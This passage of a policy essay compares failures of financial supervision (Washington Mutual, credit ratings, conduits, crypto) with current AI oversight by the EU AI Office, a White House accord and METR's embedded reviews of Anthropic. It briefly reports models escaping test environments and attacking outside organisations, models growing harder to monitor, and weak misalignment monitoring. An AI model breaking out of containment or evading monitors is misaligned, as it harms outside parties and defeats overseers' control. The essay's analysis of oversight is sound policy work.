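The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained internal records from the bank and the OTS and published its findings in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011). Between 2004 and 2008, OTS examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies in the bank's lending, property appraisals and risk management. Managers promised improvements, but examiners found the same weaknesses at later visits.

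The OTS kept the bank's rating at 2, the second-best score on the five-point scale, until February 2008. It took no formal enforcement action before 2008. In March 2008 it asked the bank's board to pass a resolution promising improvements, and in September it made a written agreement with the bank, also an informal measure. It closed the bank on 25 September, in the largest bank failure in US history.

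The repeated findings are stronger evidence of weak supervision than the total of five hundred, because a very large bank will collect many findings even when its supervisor is doing well. If examiners report the same weakness year after year and nothing happens to the bank, its managers can reasonably conclude that they may ignore the next report as well.

The OTS blamed Washington Mutual's failure on a run in which customers withdrew $16.7 billion in ten days. The run closed the bank, but depositors had good reason to worry about its mortgage losses. According to the subcommittee, the OTS did not force changes earlier because the bank was profitable, its loans were not yet defaulting in large numbers, and senior officials preferred to let managers correct problems themselves. The OTS's funding may also have mattered. The agency was funded by fees from the firms it supervised, and Washington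 Mutual paid 12% to 15% of them between 2003 and 2008, according to a 2010 review by the inspectors general of the Treasury and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

Almost all of the delay came at the deciding stage. OTS examiners had noticed the problems, and the agency had the power to issue binding orders. The delay fits the definition of forbearance because the OTS had documented the problems itself and still waited. The fees make capture plausible but don't prove it, because an agency that sincerely trusted the bank's managers would have acted the same way.

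### State laws and the choice of supervisor

Some states acted much earlier. North Carolina passed a law against predatory lending in 1999, and others followed with limits on fees, penalties and other terms, mostly for high-cost loans. But federal agencies exempted many lenders from these laws, a step called pre-emption. The OTS had claimed this power in 1996 for the thrifts it supervised. In January 2004 the OCC, which supervises national banks, declared that most state lending laws did not apply to those banks or to the mortgage companies they owned.

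The agencies wanted a lender with customers in 50 states to have one set of rules. The OCC also argued that national banks made only a small share of subprime loans, so state laws could have done little good there. *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (2017), by Marco Di Maggio and Amir Kermani, tests the effect of the 2004 decision in states with laws against predatory lending, comparing counties where national banks were common with counties where they were rare. After the decision, annual lending rose about 11% more in the counties where national banks were common. House prices and employment there also grew faster until 2006, and then fell further.

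*Partial Deregulation and Competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019) found that national banks wrote more loans with penalties for early repayment after the decision. In competitive markets, lenders not covered by the decision responded by adding other risky features, such as deferred repayment of principal. Lei Ding, Roberto Quercia, Carolina Reid and colleagues (2012) found that some kinds of loan by national banks became more likely to default, relative to loans by lenders still bound by state law.

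The three studies use a similar comparison, so they are not fully independent, and none of them shows that state laws would have prevented the boom. How far risky lending caused the wider crisis is also disputed. But together the studies make it hard to argue that pre-emption had no effect. The states had already noticed the problem, decided what to do, passed laws and put them into force. For the lenders it covered, pre-emption restarted that process under federal officials who had not yet decided to act.

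Lenders could also change supervisors. Countrywide, the largest US mortgage lender, moved its bank from the OCC to the OTS in March 2007, about five months after the final guidance. The OTS had signed the same guidance, so Countrywide's formal obligations did not change, but according to the inquiry commission the company expected the OTS to be less intrusive. The move probably affected few loans, because the market was already shrinking. The possibility of such moves mattered earlier and more widely. An agency that depends on fees has a reason to hesitate to act when its largest payers can leave. Congress abolished the OTS after the crisis.

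### Europe's year of duties without powers

Developers of general-purpose AI models cannot choose their supervisor in this way in the European Union, because only the European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act against them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) contrasts this with EU privacy law, where national authorities split enforcement and some are slow and short of staff.

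The Act's duties for these developers began on 2 August 2025. They must document their models, keep a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. But the AI Office could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm WSGR.

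This lag was a delay in obtaining power, and legislators created it deliberately. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes the year as a period for developers to comply before enforcement began. A year's grace is common in financial regulation, and the Federal Reserve gave lenders more than a year to prepare for its 2008 rule. However, at the rate METR estimated in November 2026, the AI time horizon grows about tenfold in a year, so the models the AI Office could investigate once it had its powers were far more capable than those on the market when the duties began.

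The Office can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

The staff is small for that job. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, 71 people work in the two relevant units, one for regulation and compliance and one for the risks of the most advanced models. The Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027, and a panel of 60 independent scientists advises it. Pour Demain, a policy organisation whose report Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Office's other work includes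 AI products that developers build on their own models and AI inside very large online platforms.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, calls the Office's approach until then very cooperative. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Office asked some developers of advanced models how they prevented theft of their models, how much access they gave to outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. The Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology,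 said that some developers had not received the safety questions because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Accounts differ on how the Commission learned of the OpenAI case. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Both can be true if the notification came after the post.

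The Commission toughened its language before it took tougher action. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that "the AI Act is fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). According to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), the Commission was demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks by 9 October. The AI Office had found the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient, according to Euronews reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

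In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. On 6 December a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

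About five months after the first disclosure, the Office had still not reached a decision. In that time, OpenAI and Anthropic had each released several new flagship models. The OTS was much slower with Washington Mutual, however, and the Office did not have its powers for the first few weeks.

Legal experts also doubt that the Act applies to the two incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the experts are right, the Office's powers end at roughly the point where the danger first appeared, much as the 2006 bank guidance did not cover independent lenders.

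### The case for starting with dialogue

The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" a "first tool of choice". These are working discussions with a developer about how it measures and reduces risk. The Commission keeps its formal powers for cases where these discussions are not enough. The Office held such dialogues throughout the year when it had no formal powers, and says it will continue and may intensify them.

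There are good arguments for this. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, and engineers will probably explain a weakness more freely in a technical meeting than in a reply that lawyers have checked for admissions. Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the duties, so they and the officials have a common text to discuss. A staff of 71 could not run many contested cases at once. Formal action is also slow to produce results. Christoph points out that under the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the duties taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph thinks those cases still had an effect because companies saw that the Commission was willing to investigate.

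The OTS also preferred to talk, and for years its examiners raised problems at Washington Mutual and accepted the bank's promises. They knew much more about the bank than the AI Office knows about any developer, and could walk in and read the loan files. The AI Office relies largely on what companies report. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, several civil society groups and researchers therefore ask the Office to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

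Unlike the OTS, the AI Office does not depend on fees from the companies it supervises and has no rival EU supervisor they could switch to. A developer could still put pressure on it by threatening to keep its best models out of Europe, and officials who want European firms to have those models may take the threat seriously.

Dialogue with a developer does the least harm when it has an end date. The Act allows the Commission to open a "structured dialogue" with a developer before ordering any measures, and to make the developer's commitments legally binding. Christoph expects developers to learn from the first dialogues if these produce only vague assurances. If a commitment were binding and had a deadline, the Commission could fine a company for breaking it. Washington Mutual's promises to its examiners carried no such penalty.

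## Judgement left to private assessors: structured credit

Washington Mutual sold or securitised some of the loans that its examiners criticised, including more than $100 billion of option ARMs, according to the Senate subcommittee. The supervisors of the banks and insurers that bought mortgage securities could have asked what was in the pools, but mostly they relied on credit ratings. In effect, they left it to rating agencies, which are private outside assessors that judge products for others, to notice the danger.

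### Making safe securities out of risky bonds

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains the method with two bonds that each have a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise repay $1. A bank pools the bonds and sells two claims on the pool, each paying up to $1. The junior claim, or tranche, bears the first dollar of losses, so it pays nothing if either bond defaults. The senior tranche loses money only if both default.

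If the bonds default independently, the chance that both default is 10% of 10%, or 1%. The bank has made a security with a 1% risk out of bonds with a 10% risk. The junior tranche has a 19% risk. The two tranches' risks still add up to 20%, as the separate bonds' risks did, because tranching only changes who bears the losses.

Now suppose that both bonds depend on the same local housing market and always default together. The senior tranche then has a 10% risk, the same as a single bond, and pooling has achieved nothing. Cases in between depend on the default correlation ρ, which runs from 0 for independent bonds to 1 for bonds that always default together. If each bond defaults with probability p:

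probability that both default = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

| Default correlation | Senior tranche's risk if each bond's risk is 10% | Senior tranche's risk if each bond's risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 7.2% |
| 1 | 10% | 20% |

When the bonds are independent, doubling their risk quadruples the senior tranche's risk. Errors in estimating risk and correlation also compound. An assessor who assumes that the bonds are independent and that each has a 10% risk will put the senior tranche's risk at 1%. If each bond's risk is really 20% and their correlation is 0.2, the senior tranche's risk is 7.2%. Correlation is probably harder to estimate, since an assessor needs data from several bad years to learn how often borrowers default together. Large-scale subprime lending was too new to have produced that data.

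Larger pools have a stronger effect. With three independent bonds and three tranches, the most senior tranche has a 0.1% risk, the middle one 2.8% and the junior one 27.1%. But if each bond's risk is really 20% rather than 10%, the most senior tranche's risk is 0.8%, eight times the estimate. A mistake about the bonds matters more for tranches that seem to get more protection from pooling.

A bank can also repeat the process with the junior tranches. If it pools two of them from separate two-bond pools, each with a 19% risk, and sells a new senior tranche, that tranche's risk is 19% of 19%, or 3.6%, which is lower than that of the original bonds. A CDO made from tranches of other CDOs is called a CDO-squared. Doubling the risk of the original bonds raises the new senior tranche's risk from 3.6% to 13%.

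### Small errors and large downgrades

Coval and colleagues then simulated a more realistic case, with 40 CDOs that each held 100 bonds. Every bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and would repay half its value if it did. That put the bonds just below "investment grade", the range of ratings from AAA down to BBB− that many cautious investors insist on. The simulation set the correlation at 0.20 between bonds in the same pool and at zero between pools.

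In each CDO, the junior tranche absorbed losses of up to 6% of the pool, the middle ("mezzanine") tranche absorbed the next 6%, and the senior tranche absorbed any further losses. Each default cost the pool half a percent, so the senior tranche, which made up 88% of the pool, was safe until more than 24 of the 100 bonds had defaulted. It earned an AAA rating. The mezzanine tranche had a 2.07% chance of default and earned BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating. When Coval and colleagues pooled the 40 mezzanine tranches and sliced them again in the same proportions, 94% of the resulting CDO-squared earned AAA, although every tranche in the pool was rated BBB−.

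The next table shows what happened to the ratings when the bonds turned out riskier than the assumed 5%. It leaves out plus and minus signs. Ratings below BBB are "junk", and those starting with C are close to default.

| Tranche | 5% (assumed) | 7.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDO, senior | AAA | AAA | A | BBB |
| CDO, mezzanine | BBB | B | CCC | CC |
| CDO-squared, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | B |
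| CDO-squared, mezzanine | AAA | BBB | Below the scale | Below the scale |

A rise in the bonds' default probability from 5% to 7.5% would barely change their own rating, but it lowered the CDO-squared's mezzanine tranche from AAA to BBB. At 10%, that tranche had lost half its expected value. The CDO-squared's senior tranche was still rated AAA at 10% but fell to B, well into junk, at 12.5%, so a supervisor watching that rating would get almost no warning of the collapse. Errors in the correlation did similar damage: raising it from 0.20 to 0.60 cut the expected payoff of the CDO-squared's mezzanine tranche by a quarter.

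The simulation does not reproduce any particular market, and in one respect it understates the risk of a CDO-squared, because its pools fail independently, whereas a nationwide fall in house prices hits them all at once. Ordinary CDOs did much better. Doubling the bonds' default risk reduced the senior tranche's expected payoff by only 0.01%, and its rating dropped mainly because the top grades are close together. The serious trouble came from repackaging, which the EU has since largely banned. Mortgage securities were themselves tranches, so a CDO made from them was in effect a CDO-squared. According to Moody's, the share of CDOs backed by other structured securities rose from 2.6% in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

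Actual ratings fell much as the simulation suggests. In 2007 Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs backed by mortgages and other consumer loans, including 14% of those it had first rated AAA. Of 30 AAA tranches in such CDOs that the investment bank Merrill Lynch underwrote that year, 27 fell to junk.

### Why supervisors relied on the agencies

American bank supervisors had used ratings since the 1930s. In 1936 the Comptroller of the Currency, who heads the OCC, limited banks to securities that "recognized rating manuals" listed as investment grade. Investors paid for the manuals then, but by the early 1970s the agencies were charging the issuers whose securities they rated. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, wrote ratings into its rule on how much capital brokerage firms must hold. Only ratings from "nationally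 recognized" agencies counted, and the SEC explained in 1976 that this meant Moody's, S&P and Fitch.

Even then, SEC officials argued over whether to endorse ratings that issuers paid for. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), a history that draws on the SEC's archives, shows that some staff wanted to use market prices instead. It also discusses the economist Lawrence White's suggestion that the SEC feared a bogus agency would appear and sell high grades to anyone. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy argues that the SEC in effect gave the agencies a licence, since issuers now needed a rating whether or not it gave investors any information. The economic historian Richard Sylla finds such criticism too harsh and credits the agencies' analysts with useful work. His defence is strongest for ordinary corporate bonds, because the agencies had rated those for decades but had no such record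 with CDOs.

Bank capital rules gave banks a financial incentive to hold highly rated securities. Under US rules from 2001, a bank that held $100 million of ordinary mortgages needed $4 million of capital. If it held AAA tranches of mortgage pools instead, it needed $1.6 million. A bank could cut its required capital by more than half by exchanging its own mortgages for AAA tranches of other lenders' mortgages, and no one in government had to agree that the tranches were safer.

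Issuers chose which agency to pay. In *Lessons Learned*, Kasoff and Lieber interviewed Eric Kolchinsky, who ran the group that rated CDOs of mortgage and other asset-backed securities at Moody's from 2005 to 2007. Moody's first used a simple method that estimated how many independent bonds a pool was equivalent to. For mortgage-backed CDOs the estimate was in the low teens, which produced low ratings, and around 2004 Moody's was losing business. It switched to a simulation model that gave higher ratings. After that, Kolchinsky said, "we had tremendous market share, and we usually didn't miss deals". Managers were emailed lists of the deals they had lost and asked why they had lost them.

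Kolchinsky's staff had a background in corporate bonds and did not talk to the colleagues who rated the mortgage securities inside the CDOs. They therefore knew little about the underlying loans when they judged how correlated the pools would be, and their employer gained when they assumed less correlation.

Kolchinsky has reasons to be harsh about Moody's, which took him off client work in 2007 after he questioned its ratings, and suspended him in 2009. But the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission collected other evidence that supported his account, and also found that Moody's had given the CDO group too few resources. Moody's had a lot to lose by being strict, since structured finance brought in 44% of its revenue in 2006, compared with 32% from corporate bonds.

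According to the commission, Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. It later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA that year. An agency rating securities at that pace has to apply a standard model, because its analysts cannot study each pool of loans. Mistakes in the model then affect thousands of securities at once.

Supervisors had little ability to catch those mistakes. Congress gave the SEC formal authority over the rating agencies only in 2006, and the same law barred it from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. A bank supervisor who waited for a downgrade learned of the trouble when everyone else did, after the banks had already bought the tranches.

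### Spain's rule on off-balance-sheet vehicles

Spain's experience shows that supervisors could avoid some of the damage without judging any CDOs. In other countries, banks set up legally separate companies, called conduits, which sold short-term debt to buy highly rated securities. The bank behind a conduit promised to step in if investors stopped renewing that debt, so it kept most of the risk. But if the promise lasted less than a year, capital rules required no capital for it from many European banks and, after 2004, about a tenth of the usual amount from US banks.

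The economists Viral Acharya, Philipp Schnabl and Gustavo Suarez calculated in 2013 that banks had moved $1.3 trillion of assets into conduits. When investors stopped renewing the conduits' debt in August 2007, the banks had to honour their promises to cover it and bore most of the losses.

The Bank of Spain required banks to hold the same capital against a conduit's assets as against assets on their own books. This removed most of the reason for having a conduit, and Spanish banks set up hardly any. Portugal had a similar rule with a similar result. Spain's two largest banks, Santander and BBVA, came through 2008 without a government rescue.

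Two countries are weak evidence, and Spanish banks had plenty of profitable lending to do at home during Spain's property boom. Although the rule kept banks out of one dangerous business, it did nothing to limit risky property lending. In 2012 and 2013, after the boom had ended, Spain borrowed about €41 billion from the euro area's rescue fund to repair its banks, mainly savings banks that had lent heavily against property.

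The rule was easy to apply because supervisors only had to ask who would pay if the conduit failed, not how closely mortgage defaults in Florida were correlated. A similar rule for AI would put the same duties on a developer whether it sells a model or only runs it internally. Both of the 2026 break-ins that the EU's AI Office is now examining happened during testing, when the AI Act may not apply.

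### The White House accord

AI developers are now turning to outside assessors as well. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a voluntary accord with leaders of several technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls" and to have an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board will read the internal and external auditors' reports. The accord leaves open whether Congress should later make these steps law.

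Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said a committee of about ten people would watch over it. He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The agreement's scope and enforcement were unclear that day. The companies had already taken or promised some of the steps.

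The plan resembles how listed US companies are audited. A 2002 law, passed after the Enron accounting scandal, requires a committee of independent directors to hire the auditor and, at larger companies, requires the auditor to report on internal financial controls. But the law also created a public board that inspects auditors' work and can bar them from the business. Trump's committee might do some of this for AI, but a voluntary accord gives it no legal power over auditors. Financial auditors also work from detailed accounting standards, and AI has no agreed equivalent.

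Opinions of the accord differ mostly over how far to trust the companies. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that it balances room for innovation with regulation. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that the public should trust the companies so much to police themselves after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation instead.

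### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that measures AI time horizons, reviews the reports that Anthropic publishes on the risks of its own models. In May 2026 it assessed Anthropic's argument about the risk of catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automated AI research. METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and said that it expected Anthropic to revise its public report.

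In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

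Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, outsiders cannot learn much from Anthropic not vetoing one review, because they would never see a vetoed one.

Anthropic had changed the terms a few days before that review came out. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access like an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still remove confidential information.

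METR published the first results in November. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

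The public can read that conclusion, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the assessors found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable if the evidence describes how to do AI research faster, but an outsider cannot tell whether each redaction had that purpose. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

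METR's access still revealed something that readers of Anthropic's own report could not have known. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just under two and a figure above two described as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

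That finding appeared on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it concerned. The AI time horizon roughly doubles in that time at the rate METR estimated that month, and Anthropic had meanwhile released Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Moody's rated 30 securities a day, too quickly to study them. METR studied one company carefully, but by the time it reported, the models it covered were no longer the company's newest.

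### Doubts about independence

Amodei has compared evaluators who work inside an AI company to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026), because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank cannot send its examiners away. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Rules for financial auditors would probably treat some of those ties as conflicts of interest.

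Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic gave up its veto, and METR's November findings were unflattering to the company. Evidently an assessor with friends at the company can still criticise it. But Anthropic did not have to act on those findings, so they show little about how METR would fare if its verdict could stop a release.

METR takes no payment from Anthropic, though it got free use of Anthropic's models for the November work. Anthropic does pay another assessor. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic said that the money should come from pooled or government funds but that neither existed yet.

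Accenture also has more staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, than any other customer. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture's position is hard to reconcile with that principle. There are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or must report, so outsiders have little basis for judging Accenture's work.

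### Licensing private assessors

Some proposals would give private assessors an official role. In a 2019 paper, expanded in 2023, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets". The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company in the scheme would have to hire a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the outcomes.

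Private regulators could pay enough to keep engineers from leaving for the AI companies, and they could change their tests as the technology changes, without waiting for a government to rewrite its rules. Hadfield and Clark recognise that companies might look for the most lenient regulator, and they rely on government oversight of the regulators to prevent this.

Whether that oversight would work depends on how soon bad outcomes appear. A government that had licensed rating agencies by results would have judged them successful in 2005, because house prices were rising and few AAA tranches had failed. The evidence against the agencies appeared all at once in 2007. Regulatory markets therefore suit frequent, visible harms, such as chatbots giving dangerous medical advice, much better than rare disasters.

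California has considered a related approach. In June 2025 an expert group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended more outside assessment of frontier models and legal protection for researchers who test them in good faith. SB 813, a bill introduced that year, proposed that the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers, who would then gain some protection in lawsuits. Like the AAA rating in bank capital rules, the certificate would have financial value, so developers would have a strong reason to choose whichever organisation granted it most easily. METR's reviews bring no such reward, so Anthropic has less reason to press for a good one.

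### The dispute over a self-regulatory body

US brokerage firms are supervised differently. Nearly all of them must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. The SEC supervises FINRA. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, proposes a similar body for AI. Every major frontier developer except xAI already belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that coordinates work on risk, but the article argues that the Forum lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight.

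Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, accepts that such a body could play a part but denies that it could replace public regulation. In *Financial Crises Teach Us...*, an essay for the Roosevelt Institute, Steele (2026) warns against a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. The history of credit ratings supports that concern. About 150 rating agencies existed before the financial crisis, but the SEC had recognised only ten, and it did not publish its criteria until Congress required it to in 2006. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler, a former chair of the US communications regulator, agrees with Steele that self-regulation is not enough.

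Defenders of private assessors reply that government agencies cannot match their expertise. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, wants private evaluators to do the technical work, although he opposes a single AI version of FINRA. He draws partly on the history of securities regulation. In the 1930s the exchanges governed themselves, and the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, said the government would keep its shotgun "behind the door". The exchanges performed worse than Congress wanted, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much greater control over self-regulatory bodies. That same year the SEC gave the rating agencies their privileged role without any comparable control over them.

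Frazier thinks an AI body would follow the same path, partly for constitutional reasons. US courts let private organisations help regulate only if public officials keep the final authority. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. Losing a licence to release models could cost an AI developer billions of dollars, so courts would presumably demand at least as much review. More government review would mean more delay, though speed was the main reason for using a private body.

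He proposes dividing the work among several private evaluators, each specialising in one kind of risk and supervised by an agency that already knows the field. An evaluator of cybersecurity risks, for example, would answer to the government's cybersecurity agency. Another federal body would set a minimum standard for all the evaluators. Private evaluators could test, audit and develop methods, but only public officials could block a release or impose a penalty. If private evaluators did make such decisions, officials would at least have to review them promptly before they took effect.

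Frazier expects competition to improve the evaluators' methods. But Kolchinsky, drawing on his experience at Moody's, told Kasoff and Lieber that more competition among private rating agencies was not the answer, because issuers would take their business to the most generous one. Frazier sees this danger and relies on the federal minimum standard to contain it. The standard could do so only if officials knew enough to notice when an evaluator was being lenient, and defenders of private expertise say governments lack that knowledge.

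### Who pays, who picks and who can check

The table leaves aside government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute.

| Arrangement | Who pays the assessor | Who picks it | Who can check its result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings before 2007 | The issuer | The issuer | Investors, mostly after borrowers defaulted |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies free tokens | Anthropic | Readers, apart from redacted evidence |
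| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No agreed standard |
| White House accord | Not settled | Each company | The company's board |
| Regulatory markets | The AI company | The AI company, from a licensed list | The licensing government |
| A body like FINRA | Member companies, through fees | Nobody, as membership is compulsory | A federal agency |

Who chooses an assessor may matter more than who pays it. FINRA's members fund it, but they cannot switch to a more lenient regulator, so it has less reason to please any one of them. But compulsory membership does not guarantee good supervision. FINRA and its predecessor inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years without discovering his multibillion-dollar fraud, and the SEC missed it too, despite repeated complaints.

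In 2009 the national association of American insurance regulators stopped using ratings to set insurers' capital for mortgage securities. It hired the investment manager PIMCO to estimate the losses instead, which changed both who chose the assessor and who paid it. Kolchinsky, who went to work for the association, favours a quasi-public agency on this model, with salaried staff who have no reason to seek market share. The economists Bo Becker and Marcus Opp found that by 2012 insurers needed only about a fifth of the capital that the old ratings would have required, partly because the new method gave insurers credit for losses they had already recorded. Even so, having regulators choose the assessor did not make the requirements stricter, because the regulators also decided how to use its estimates.

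Another remedy is to let a second assessor see the same evidence. Since 2010 the SEC has required firms that arrange structured securities to make the information they give one rating agency available to others, so that those agencies can publish their own ratings. Few agencies have done this, probably because nobody pays for the extra rating. A second AI evaluator would also lack funding, and Anthropic would be even less willing to share research secrets with several outsiders.

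A public official would be a more natural second reader. Bank examination reports are secret, but the supervisor has read them, and the bank cannot decide what to leave out. The White House accord gives no US official a comparable right to see what Anthropic removed from METR's report. The EU's AI Office can already demand documents from developers, and could ask for the removed evidence without publishing it.

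## Products outside the rules: crypto-assets

Washington Mutual's supervisors had the power to give the bank binding orders years before it failed, but officials looking at a new crypto-asset first had to work out whether any law gave them that power. Two agencies in the same country could reach different answers.

Legislators can draw the regulatory perimeter, the limit of a supervisor's legal power, by type of firm (any company with a banking licence), activity (taking deposits) or product. For crypto, US law relied mostly on the type of product. If a token is a security, the legal term for shares, bonds and similar investments, the SEC has power over its sale and over the exchanges that trade it. If it is a commodity, like wheat or gold, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervises futures and other contracts based on its price. But the CFTC does not supervise ordinary buying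 and selling of the commodity itself, where it can only sue over fraud or manipulation. If an exchange traded only commodity tokens, therefore, no federal supervisor checked that it looked after its customers' money. Most US exchanges held state licences meant for money-transfer companies such as Western Union.

### Which supervisor was in charge

In spring 2016 a group of programmers launched The DAO, an investment fund that ran on software and had no directors. Buyers paid about $150 million in ether, a cryptocurrency, for tokens that let them vote on projects and share the profits. An attacker drained about a third of the money that June. In July 2017, almost 15 months after the sale began, the SEC published a report on whether the tokens had been securities. The SEC applied a test from a 1946 Supreme Court case about orange groves, which asks whether people invest money in a common enterprise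 and reasonably expect profits from the efforts of others. The DAO's tokens met the test, so the organisers should have registered the sale. The SEC brought no charges and presented its report as a warning.

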